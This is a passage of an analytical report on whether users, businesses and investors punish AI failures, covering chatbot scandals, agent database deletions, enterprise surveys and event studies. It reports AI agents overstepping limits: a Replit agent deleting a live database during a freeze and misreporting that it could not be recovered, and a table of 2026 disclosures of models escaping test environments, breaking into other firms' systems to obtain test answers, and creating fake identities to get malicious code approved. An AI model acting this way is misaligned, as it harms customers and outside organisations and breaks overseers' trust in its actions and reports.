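Later failures show that controls can limit the damage without preventing it. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in May 2024. In June 2024 a fault in the system that publishes the American price bands halted trading in dozens of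 shares. Some shares in Berkshire Hathaway, worth more than $600,000 each, traded at $185 before the exchange cancelled the trades.

### How trading differs from consumer AI

Knight's managers knew the size of their loss within days, and nearly all of it fell on their own firm. When a coding agent deletes a customer's database, the customer suffers first, and the developer may never pay anything. Knight is therefore close to the most favorable example for the view that markets discipline careless firms, and even in this case the discipline came only after the damage.

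The flash crash is a closer match for many AI failures because the selling program worked as instructed, the harm fell mostly on people other than its owner, and several parties could plausibly blame one another. The response came mainly from regulators and exchanges, who changed the market to reduce the harm from similar programs.

Trading also leaves better records. Kirilenko and colleagues could identify the account behind every trade in the futures contract, and no regulator has comparable records of what coding agents do. But even in finance, nobody saw all the activity as it happened. The SEC oversees shares and the CFTC oversees futures, and the official report on the flash crash took almost five months. The Chicago Fed found that at times no firm, broker, exchange or clearing house knew all of a trading firm's positions. Tabb told the Senate that regulators lacked the tools to understand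 what fast traders were doing.

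## Did chatbot scandals drive users away?

Scandals have mostly not driven users away from chatbots, even though people can delete one app and install a rival's for free within minutes. Waymo's passengers had no other driverless service to switch to, and investors who distrusted trading programs could hardly avoid them, so if scandals drive users away anywhere, it should be from chatbots. The clearest case of people switching chatbots followed a business decision by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rather than a malfunction. This history bears on agents only indirectly.

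### From Tay to Air Canada

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from what people wrote to it. Users soon got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Apart from a brief accidental reappearance a week later, it never returned. Because Microsoft took Tay offline, nobody knows whether people would have kept talking to it. In China, Microsoft kept running a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, which had about 40 million users.

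Microsoft's next scandal did less damage. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, and within ten days it had told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft limited conversations to five questions, then gradually relaxed the limit. Three weeks after the reporter's article, Microsoft announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users and that about a third of the people trying the chatbot were new to Bing. Millions were still on a waiting list, so, as with Waymo in 2024, people too frightened to join would not have shown up in the figures.

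In February 2024, Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew racially diverse groups of Nazi-era German soldiers, and Google stopped it from drawing people. The feature came back six months later, at first only for paying customers. Google published no regular user figures for Gemini at the time, so the number of users it lost, if any, is unknown. While the feature was off, anyone who wanted a picture of a person had to use another tool, whether or not the scandal had offended them.

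That May, Google began putting AI-written answers above its search results for American users. Some recommended adding glue to pizza or eating a rock every day. Google showed AI answers less often for a while, but by October it was extending them to more than 100 countries and expected them to reach over a billion people a month. That reach is weak evidence that people liked the answers, because Google shows them to people who haven't asked for them.

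In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had misdescribed the airline's rules on bereavement fares. The case got worldwide publicity, but people choose an airline for its prices and routes, so a chatbot's mistake gives most of them no reason to switch.

### What growing totals can hide

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users in autumn 2025 to more than a billion in October 2026.

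These totals rule out a mass departure from chatbots, but fast growth could hide a large loss, as with Cursor's revenue. ChatGPT grew by about 9% a month on average between the first two dates. A scandal that set ChatGPT's growth back by a month in late 2025 would have left it with about 70 million fewer weekly users. OpenAI missed its internal target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). Scandals may have contributed, but so may competition or a shortage of people who had not yet tried ChatGPT.

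Total usage figures also don't show users moving between companies. The research firm Apptopia estimates in *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) that ChatGPT's share of American daily users among the seven leading mobile chatbot apps fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while Gemini's rose from about 13% to 25%. Apptopia credits Google's ability to build Gemini into Android phones and its search engine. That advantage brings in users regardless of Gemini's reputation, so Gemini's growth doesn't show that people have forgiven its early mistakes.

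### Grok's downloads rose during its scandals

In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X. It also repeated a phrase popular with neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour, according to *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025).

Within days of the posts, xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and said it had joined a list of suppliers from which federal agencies can buy (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). The Pentagon announced contracts of the same size with Anthropic and Google on the same day, so officials had probably planned the award before the posts, though they could still have delayed it. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the decision that September, but xAI had kept its new customer despite the scandal.

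Individual users don't appear to have left Grok either. The marketing firm SeoProfy estimates that its daily iPhone downloads rose from 52,000 to 197,000 in the few days to 11 July. But xAI released a new version, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after the worst of the antisemitic posts, and the launch is a more likely reason for the increase than the scandal.

Grok's downloads rose during the second scandal. In late December 2025, X users began asking the chatbot to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Big Technology reported that its daily downloads went from about 500,000 to nearly a million as the news broke. Sherwood News found that it had climbed from 44th to 4th place in Apple's app store while three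 US senators were asking Apple to remove it.

Grok's share of American users also rose. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) put it at 17.8% in January, up from 14% in December, based on Apptopia's data. Apptopia itself published lower figures, 15.2%, up from 12%, but the increase is about the same.

Some people may have installed the app out of curiosity, and others because they wanted the images. X's first response, limiting the image tool on X to paying users, may have added to the downloads. Sherwood News noted that this left the separate Grok app and website largely untouched, so anyone who wanted the tool for free had a reason to install the app. The download figures don't show why people installed it, and Grok had already been gaining users for months before the scandal.

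Most of the people harmed were not Grok users. The images showed women, while Big Technology reports that 82% of Grok's weekly users over the previous six months were male. If the feature attracted customers, then xAI's loss from users leaving (*L* in the safety-budget model) was negative, and only officials, advertisers or investors could have given it a reason to prevent the harm.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access within about three weeks, after promises of better safeguards. Investors seemed less worried than the two governments. xAI announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, when the scandal was already international news. By then, though, most of the investors had probably committed, and the press had been reporting talks about such a round since November.

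Grok's share slipped to 13.5% in March, and its downloads fell by 13%. X had further restricted the image tool by then, but March was also the month Anthropic's Claude gained the most. According to a filing by SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, Grok's features had about 117 million monthly users at the end of March, up from 89 million three months earlier (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March*, 2026). Grok therefore gained more users from other sources during those months than it lost to the scandal.

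### Deaths linked to ChatGPT and Character.AI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had said earlier that month that ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users, and by October it had more than 800 million. ChatGPT's share of American users fell in the months after the lawsuit, but it had already dropped from 69.1% in January 2025 to 57% in August, according to Apptopia. Google released a popular image editor for Gemini in the same week as the lawsuit, and over the following months Gemini gained most of the share ChatGPT lost. Parents frightened for their children would probably not have chosen another general-purpose chatbot in such numbers.

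Some of ChatGPT's most attached users were angry instead that OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, when it launched GPT-5 that August. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users protested, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). The company had listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so the protesters were pressing it to keep a model that it considered worse in this respect. OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

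Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, fared worse. A mother in Florida sued the company in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued too. In October 2025 the company announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, as Fortune (2025) reported. A year later it filed for bankruptcy.

Character.AI had lost users by the time it was in bankruptcy court. Its chief executive told the Financial Times in August 2025 that it had 20 million monthly users, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With 'AI Friends'*. The company's sworn declaration to the bankruptcy court gives about 12 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, points out that it is unclear from the declaration whether the company counted users before or after it excluded teenagers. If the two figures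 are comparable, the app lost about 8 million users, or about 40%.

The ban on teenagers explains part of the fall. The chief executive said that fewer than 10% of users had reported being under 18 (TechYes, *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*). On that basis, the ban would account for at most 2 million of the lost users. The true number is probably higher, since children have a reason to claim to be adults.

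Adults had other complaints. 404 Media's *'Lobotomized': Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes users in revolt over advertisements, usage limits and "frustrating guardrails". These users wanted fewer restrictions, so if any left, the company's attempts to make the app safer were part of the reason. There is little evidence that adults left because the deaths horrified them. Monthly subscription revenue grew from about $0.6 million in January 2024, before the first lawsuit, to $2.8 million in August 2026. The company attributed the growth partly to more marketing.

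Character.AI's bankruptcy had causes besides the loss of users. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to 404 Media's reporting as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company partly blamed its legal costs but admitted that the business was unsustainable even without them. Other chatbot companies also lose money but survive because investors keep funding them. According to Rijo, lawsuits and regulators scared those investors away from Character.AI.

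The Character.ai app may outlast the company. In December 2026 a buyer won the auction for the app with a bid of just over $32 million and will keep it running, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Investors had valued the business at $1 billion in 2023. Users still spent an average of two hours a day on the app, even though the owners lost nearly everything.

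### The Pentagon contract

On 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon almost immediately. People who objected were reacting to OpenAI's decision, since ChatGPT had not malfunctioned.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis by the research firm Sensor Tower, reports that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose almost ninefold that day, and its downloads fell by 13%. Downloads of Claude grew by 37% on Friday and a further 51% on Saturday, when Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart. On Monday, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT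 for the first time.

The rise in uninstalls doesn't show how many people left. If one user in 1,000 deletes an app on an ordinary day, a fourfold rise means four in 1,000. Lee puts ChatGPT's daily users in the US only 2% below the previous week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Visits to ChatGPT's website on Sunday were 17% lower than the week before, but Lee compares that Sunday with a Monday, when more people are at work.

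ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, according to Shopifreaks. But OpenAI had reported 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 900 million in February 2026, so uninstalls would have roughly doubled even if users had been no more likely to leave. By that estimate, the uninstall rate per user was well above normal in March and almost back to normal in April.

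Apptopia's estimates of each app's share of American daily users cover the months on either side of the contract.

| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 25% | 1.5% | 15.2% |
| February | 42% | 25% | nearly 4% | 15.3% |
| March | 38.7% | 25% | 10% | 13.5% |
| April | 38.1% | 25% | 13.1% | No figure |

Claude gained far more market share in March than in February, but ChatGPT lost about 3.3 percentage points in each month, even though the contract came at the very end of February. The whole market grew by 5% in March, so ChatGPT's daily users fell by only about 3%, and Apptopia found that ChatGPT's downloads rose by 8%. ChatGPT's share had been falling since well before the contract, and that decline could account for the whole March loss. But if the decline was about to slow, as it did in April, the contract may have driven away users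 in March who would otherwise have stayed.

Analysts disagree about how much the contract contributed to Claude's rise. In early March, Apptopia mainly credited a better product and advertising, and noted that the app had been climbing since late January. Lee's rankings support this, since Claude rose from 124th on Apple's chart on 28 January to roughly the top 20 or 30 by 22 February. But daily use then grew by 167% in a month, which an Apptopia executive described as "a step function, not a trend line". Sensor Tower, in a report that The American Bazaar (2026) summarises, cited the contract as an example of an event that makes people switch. Most likely, Claude was already growing and the dispute made millions of people aware of it.

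Switching was easy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 chatbot users, found that people routinely use two or three chatbots and choose between them by task. Of the 14 who had made Claude their main tool after using another, 11 came from ChatGPT. Claude users had also recently gained a way to import what another chatbot had stored about them. Someone can also keep both apps but move most of their questions to Claude, so uninstalls and daily user counts miss some of the switching.

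Many of the new users seem to have stayed with Claude at least until April, although its share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites slipped from 2.91% to 2.66% that month, after more than doubling in March (TechRadar, 2026). ChatGPT was back at the top of the American app chart by mid-March, 9to5Mac reported. It still had more than a billion monthly users in June, but its share of the world market had dropped below half (Hale, 2026).

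### Why the contract moved people and other scandals did not

The contract gave users a reason to prefer one rival, Anthropic, which offered a similar product and had just refused the terms its government customer wanted. A wrong or offensive answer rarely gives users such a reason, because every chatbot produces some. The experiments on distrust suggest that people who read about one AI system's error expect other systems to make similar errors. People who expect this have little reason to switch.

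It also matters who gets hurt. Satisfied Grok users can keep using it without being harmed by the images it made of strangers, and most ChatGPT users were not personally affected by the deaths of teenagers they never met. A product that harms its own paying customers, such as a coding agent that deletes their data, might lose them faster.

Apptopia found that from December 2025 to April 2026, almost none of the heaviest American users of AI apps stopped using them altogether from one month to the next, while about half of the lightest users did. With so much turnover among light users, it would be hard to notice if a scandal drove some of them away. The proportion of people in Apptopia's data who actively used AI apps rose from 32.1% to 35.0% over the same months, which included both the Grok images and the Pentagon dispute.

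The fear of losing users therefore gives developers an uneven incentive for safety. Users reward a company for taking a public stand they admire and for keeping features they enjoy. They did little to punish xAI for harming people who weren't its customers, and some of the loudest complaints from OpenAI and Character.AI users were about changes that made the products safer.

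## Have agent failures slowed the use of agents in business?

Businesses kept buying AI agents after the best-known failures of 2025 and 2026, and sellers of coding agents kept growing fast. Some of these failures hurt the product's paying customers, unlike Grok's images of strangers. In August 2026, fewer businesses said they would let agents change live systems without a person's approval, but that finding comes from one series of small surveys.

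### Replit's deleted database

Replit's agent builds apps from instructions in ordinary English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was testing it on his own app. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the app's live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, but he recovered it himself.

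The product's design was partly at fault. As SaaStr explains, Replit apps used one database for both testing and live customers, and the agent could change it directly. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that every app would get separate test and live databases and that the agent would work only on the test one by default. Replit also improved its tools for restoring old data and began work on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Masad offered Lemkin a refund, SFist (2025) reported. SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that users still could not enforce a freeze.

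Just after the deletion, Lemkin asked on X how "anyone on planet earth" could use the agent for live systems, but he kept using it. According to a later SaaStr post, he built more than ten live apps in 125 days, and people had used them over 750,000 times. By its 2026 conference, SaaStr was running its business with three people and more than 21 agents (SaaStr, 2026). Lemkin is not a typical customer, since few people get a chief executive's personal attention when software fails.

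Replit's revenue suggests that most other customers stayed too. Sacra's *Replit at $106M ARR* estimates that its annualised revenue grew from $16 million at the end of 2024 to $106 million in June 2025, the month before the deletion. Asplund's *Replit at $253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY* puts it at about $253 million in October. These are all Sacra's estimates, but Replit itself said it had passed $150 million in September, according to Briefly's *Vibe coding startup Replit is projecting $1 billion in revenue*.

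On these estimates, Replit added about $15 million of annualised revenue a month before the deletion and about $37 million a month after it. Its monthly growth rate fell from roughly 37% to 24%, but growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger. As with Cursor, growth this fast could hide the loss of some customers.

Replit's valuation did not visibly suffer. Sacra reported in July that the company was raising money at a $3 billion valuation, and the round closed at that valuation in September. Six months later, investors valued Replit at $9 billion (TechCrunch, *Replit snags $9B valuation 6 months after hitting $3B*). The higher valuation partly reflects hopes for future revenue, because Replit did not disclose its revenue at that point. *Replit raises USD $400m, hits USD $9bn AI valuation* (Bacudo, 2026) reports only a target.

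Asplund offers a reason why customers stayed. Many of Replit's business users work in marketing or sales operations, not engineering, and build tools for their own companies. Once a tool is in use, they tend to stay because it depends on Replit's built-in login and storage, and they would have to rebuild it to move to another service. Keeping everything in one place exposed Lemkin's data to the agent, but it also helps keep customers from leaving.

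### Who lost business after the PocketOS deletion?

When Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026, customers had even less guidance about which company to avoid. Mallett (2026) wrongly reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates Cursor. Crane, PocketOS's founder, blamed the whole industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building safeguards.

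A customer who agreed with Crane had no obvious reason to replace Cursor with a rival coding agent. They could instead store backups elsewhere, or stop an agent from using powerful digital keys. Both precautions reduce the damage an agent can do without reducing how much work it does.

Some customers may still have moved from Cursor to a competitor, but that would not mean they gave up coding agents. Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, was worth $26 billion in May 2026, the month after the deletion, and has grown quickly since. It had already been selling Devin for well over a year, so the deletion may not explain its growth.

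### The disclosures of July and August 2026

Over about three weeks in the summer of 2026, several leading developers disclosed that models had acted outside the limits of a test. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists five disclosures.

| Date of disclosure | Developer of the model | What the model did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Two models left a closed test environment and broke into another company's systems to get the answers to a test | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
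| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude models got into live systems without permission in three incidents, one of which went unnoticed for months | Other organisations |
| 5 August | Meta | A model broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test | An outside company |
| 5 August | Anthropic (the UK's AI Security Institute ran the test) | A model made fake online identities to get malicious code approved | A software developer |
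| Early August | Moonshot AI | A model left its test environment to look up answers | No outside victim named |

Unlike the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, these failures happened while developers or a government institute were testing models. None of the victims in the table was harmed by an agent it had bought and put to work, and no business lost anything in these failures by using Claude or ChatGPT for its own tasks.

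Businesses could still learn from these failures. TechTarget observes that the models were trying to complete a task, not pursuing malicious aims, and that an unintended opening let them do it in a way nobody had expected. A company agent with access to customer records or payment software could do the same. TechTarget advises managers to find out what an agent might do once connected to their systems, and how fast they could stop it. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer it interviewed, warned that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make it worse with further actions.

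That advice concerns permissions, and a company can follow it without cancelling a contract. Changing suppliers would not have helped much, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot were all on the list and few other major developers remained. So if the disclosures affected business customers, the effect should have appeared first in what those customers let agents do alone.

### Before and after: VentureBeat's surveys

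At the time, the technology news site VentureBeat was running a series of surveys called VB Pulse. VentureBeat asks readers and panel members whether their firms let AI agents put changes into production, the live systems a business runs on, without human review once automated tests have passed. It surveyed 108 firms in July 2026 and received 140 responses in August. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares the two months. The first two rows of the table cover only firms that use autonomous agents.

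| Answer | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow unreviewed production changes, or plan to within a year | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval | 20% | 42% |
| Use OpenAI's own evaluation tools | 31% | 59% |
| Expect human review to be the fastest-growing reliability investment | 31% | 30% |
| Expect safety and policy evaluation to be the fastest-growing reliability investment | 16% | 11% |

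The fall from 75% to 56% is too large to be explained by random sampling error. If the respondents were random samples, with about 100 agent-using firms in July and 118 in August, the true fall would probably be between 7 and 31 points. But both groups chose to take part, and August's respondents were mostly different people from July's. The calculation leaves out the error this introduces, which is the largest source of error.

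One known difference between the groups is that people with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. They were more permissive than the other respondents in both months, so having more of them should have raised the August figure and does not explain the fall. The share fell from 88% to 61% among these decision-makers and, by subtraction, from roughly 65% to 50% among everyone else.

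The third row of the table is more troubling. It shows use of OpenAI's tools for judging agents nearly doubling in a month, which is hard to believe because firms build their testing around particular tools. The August survey probably reached more of OpenAI's customers than the July one did. If the two groups differed that much in their choice of supplier, they may also have differed in their attitude to human approval, and some of the 19-point fall may not reflect a change of mind. If the increase is real, many firms adopted OpenAI's tools in the weeks after OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, which would count just as much against the view that customers punish failure.

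In VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), a survey of 157 firms in June, 34% already let agents make unreviewed changes and another 33% were working towards it. The fall in August was therefore not just a return to normal after an unusual July. In August the figures were 27% and 20% of all respondents, or 32% and 24% of those with agents. On either basis, the share of firms working towards unreviewed changes fell more than the share already allowing them. Most firms that already let agents act alone seem to have continued, while others postponed doing so.

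### Were the disclosures the cause?

The timing fits, since OpenAI's disclosure came late in July and the others had followed by the second week of August. The content fits too, because OpenAI's and Moonshot's models had both searched for the answers to their tests. VentureBeat had asked whether firms would rely on automated tests alone, and managers who had read about the disclosures had a specific reason to trust such tests less.

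But as Plumb makes clear, VentureBeat's data do not show why respondents answered as they did. She rules out one cause, the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, because it appeared on 12 September, after the survey. The data do not rule out a bad experience with a firm's own agents, a new company policy or advice from an auditor. If the survey had named the incidents and asked whether respondents had heard of them, VentureBeat could have compared those who had with those who hadn't.

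The answers about spending show little sign of new concern about safety. The share of respondents naming safety and policy evaluation fell from 16% to 11%, but a change that small could be chance in groups of this size. This category covers checking whether an agent refuses when it should, follows policy and avoids harmful output. Respondents could name only one area, so a firm might spend much more on safety evaluation and still name something else. The share naming human review stayed at about 30% even though twice as many agent users expected to keep human approval, perhaps because keeping an existing approval step costs nothing extra.

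These are also the budgets of firms that use agents. They do not show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta spent on making models safer.

### Firms whose own agents had failed

Firms also see their own agents fail, but VentureBeat's July survey suggests that this doesn't make them more cautious. *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026), by the customer-experience firm Renascence, reports that 49% of the firms surveyed said an agent or AI feature had passed their tests and then caused a problem customers could see. For 24%, this had happened more than once. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* found that these firms were the most likely to remove people from deployment decisions, and Renascence puts the share doing so at 85%.

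Heavy use of agents, rather than bad experiences, probably made these firms bolder. Firms that use agents heavily have more chances to suffer a failure and more to gain from dropping human approval, since checking thousands of changes by hand is slow and expensive. The failures don't appear to have given these firms much confidence, because VentureBeat attributes July's rise in trust in automated tests, from 5% to 13% of firms, mainly to those that had not yet had such a failure. They apparently judged that acting fast was worth some mistakes in front of customers, which is roughly what people would expect if they think demand for agents outweighs the effect of failures.

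Failures of this kind are common and rarely make the news. By August, 61% of respondents whose firms test agents before release had seen at least one such failure in the past year. According to a TechRadar headline that September, more than half of UK firms reported that an agent had "gone rogue" and affected their business or customers (Cawley (2026), in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*). Many managers therefore learn little from a story about another firm's agent.

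### Why three in four companies withdrew an agent

A much larger survey, Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), asked 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries about agents that communicate with customers. It found that 74% of the organisations that had put such an agent into use later shut one down or returned to an earlier arrangement. This may not mean that businesses are retreating from agents.

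ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* confirms that Sinch, which sells communications services to businesses, paid for the survey. Sinch concludes that satisfaction with communications infrastructure predicts success with AI agents better than the quality of a company's safeguards does. It compared 4,656 pairs of survey answers and found the strongest correlation, 0.52, between satisfaction with infrastructure and confidence in agents. This is weak evidence, because people who are inclined to answer positively will tend to rate both highly.

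The 74% figure counts organisations that withdrew at least one agent, as TechRadar reported, so a company that paused one of its twenty agents for a week counts the same as one that gave up its only agent. In the same survey, 62% of organisations had agents in live use and 88% expected to have them by the end of 2026. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* adds that 98% were increasing their AI investment that year. Most of these companies withdrew an agent but continued with others.

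The reasons for these rollbacks had more to do with harm to customers than with publicity. Exposure of personal data led to a rollback at 31% of organisations, and false or damaging statements led to one at 22%, while 16% could not work out what had gone wrong. When Sinch asked about the effects of a failure, 34% named damage to their reputation and 35% named extra work for human support staff.

Companies that described their safeguards as fully mature had a higher rollback rate, 81%. Sinch says this is because they notice failures that others miss, which is plausible, but they may also run more agents. Either way, their willingness to withdraw a faulty agent seems to reflect care more than disillusionment, and a company that can switch an agent off quickly may feel safer about trying the next one.

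Not everyone in a company hears about these failures. At the same organisations, 77% of technical leaders reported a rollback, compared with 69% of business leaders. If the people who sign contracts know less about failures than the engineers who fix them, the supplier is less likely to lose the contract. The rate of reported rollbacks also varied by region, and was only 63% in North America, according to Sinch.

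Sinch reports that 91% of companies that had rolled back an agent had evaluated a new communications provider or were doing so, and presents this as a sign that failures make companies look for other providers. But 86% of all companies had at least talked to alternative providers in the past year, so the failures may have made little difference.

### Other reasons for using fewer agents

Official figures have shown one decline in business use of AI. In September 2025, Fortune reported that US Census Bureau data showed adoption starting to fall among large companies. Fortune described companies reassessing the practical value of AI, rather than reacting to the Replit deletion less than two months earlier. A widely read MIT survey had just reported that 95% of generative AI pilots at large companies were failing to deliver results. The Census figures also cover AI in general, and most companies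 using it in 2025 had no agent that could delete data.

In the same article, Kelly Monahan, who runs research at the freelance marketplace Upwork, said that "humans are coming back into the loop". VentureBeat found something similar a year later, but the shift she described happened without a comparable series of scandals, at a time when managers doubted that AI was paying for itself.

Doubts about returns have also led companies to run fewer agents. Salesforce, which sells agents and uses them internally, went from hundreds of them to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. "We chased too much all at once," Andy White, a senior vice-president, said in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026). Kyndryl, a technology services company, stopped counting its agents. Every department at Salesforce was still using agents, so the drop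 in their number doesn't mean that adoption there collapsed.

The mining company Freeport-McMoRan started with fewer agents, using them to process about $500 million of invoices for one product line over six months. It saved money and plans to extend them to other product lines. A person can find and correct an invoice error later, which makes invoice processing a comfortable first use for agents.

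### Revenue after the summer disclosures

Sales of coding agents did not fall after the disclosures. Cognition's annualised revenue was nearly $900 million in early September 2026, when it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $48 billion, according to *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (Riley, 2026). Cognition (2026), whose customers include GE Aerospace and the carmaker Rivian, said its annualised revenue passed $1 billion on 25 September. *Cognition's Latest Financing Sets Valuation at $78 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by 3 December annualised revenue was above $1.4 billion and the valuation was $78 billion.

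That is growth of more than half in three months. The figures come from one fast-growing company, Cognition, which chose when to publish them. Cognition had not disclosed an incident, so customers might have moved to it from the coding products of developers that had. But if the disclosures had frightened businesses away from coding agents in general, Cognition should have suffered too.

Revenue can also be a poor guide to how many companies use agents. Sellers often charge by the amount of work an agent does, so a few heavy users can make up for many customers who leave. And large companies sign contracts months in advance, so a customer that lost confidence in August may still have been paying in December.

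### Do failures reduce autonomy more than use?

The experiments on distrust suggested that companies might respond to a failure by keeping their agents and supervising them more closely.

The summer of 2026 fits that pattern. Cognition's revenue rose, while VentureBeat's surveys found a fall in the share of firms that allowed unreviewed changes or planned to. The comparison is rough because Cognition's customers and VentureBeat's respondents are different groups, and because the share planning to allow such changes fell more than the share already allowing them.

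Companies became less reluctant to give agents permissions in the months after the Replit deletion of July 2025, the opposite of what we would expect if the deletion had made them more cautious. That July, only 6% of 603 business and technology leaders said they fully trusted agents to run core processes by themselves, according to a Harvard Business Review survey sponsored by Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software (Lichtenberg, 2025). By November, the proportion of product leaders who resisted giving agents permissions had fallen to 63.3%, and nearly 40% were open to it (PYMNTS, 2026). More companies also moved from considering agents to testing or using them that autumn.

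Perhaps one failure at a start-up was easy to dismiss. Replit explained the cause and fixed the design within days, whereas the 2026 disclosures involved several of the best-known developers and came one after another. Agents also improved between July and November 2025, which may have encouraged managers more than Lemkin's story discouraged them.

Other surveys from August 2026 seem to contradict VentureBeat's, but at least one of them asked a different question. *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) reports that 98% of business leaders surveyed by Caylent, a cloud services company, would let agents make changes in production by themselves if the right safeguards were in place. Respondents could imagine whatever safeguards they liked, while VentureBeat asked about automated tests with no human review, so the same person could honestly say yes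 to Caylent and no to VentureBeat.

In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), published on 12 August, 61% of leaders expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. Deloitte must have collected most or all of these answers before the disclosures. Even so, firms that put off autonomy in August had probably not given up on it.

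A company can also reduce one kind of autonomy while increasing another. Replit responded to the 2025 deletion by keeping its agent away from live data. In November 2026 it launched Missions, in which a customer sets a goal and a budget and a swarm of agents works out how to reach the goal. Replit (2026) describes using Missions to build a monitoring system in two days for less than $3,000. These agents make far more decisions alone than the one that deleted Lemkin's database, but within boundaries that the customer sets. Customers would have had good reason to refuse Missions if Replit had not first separated test data from live data.

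Customers who insist on human approval affect a developer's incentive to prevent mistakes in two opposite ways. They catch some of the agent's mistakes at their own expense, so the developer has fewer public failures to fear and, in the safety-budget model, less reason to pay for prevention. But a person can approve only so many changes in a day, which reduces sales for a developer that charges by the amount of work. The developer can recover those sales by making agents that customers are willing to let work without approval.

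## Do investors punish companies for AI failures?

A listed company's share price tends to fall when its AI fails publicly. The average fall is probably small, and researchers have trouble distinguishing it from ordinary price movements. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had two much larger falls, but investors' fear of its rivals seems to explain them better than any harm its AI did. Published valuations of private AI companies have rarely dropped after a failure.

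### How an event study works

An event study starts with a period before the news, in which the researcher measures how a share usually moves with the market. The abnormal return on any later day is

*R* − (*α* + *β*·*Rm*)

*R* is the share's actual return and *Rm* is the market's. The expression in brackets is the expected return, where *α* is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move and *β* is how strongly the share's return moves with the market's. The table shows an invented company with an *α* of zero and a *β* of 1.2, whose AI system makes a widely reported mistake.

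| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the news | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Day of the news | −1.0% | −1.2% | −4.2% | −3.0% |
| Day after the news | +1.0% | +1.2% | +1.9% | +0.7% |
| Sum | | +0.6% | −1.9% | −2.5% |

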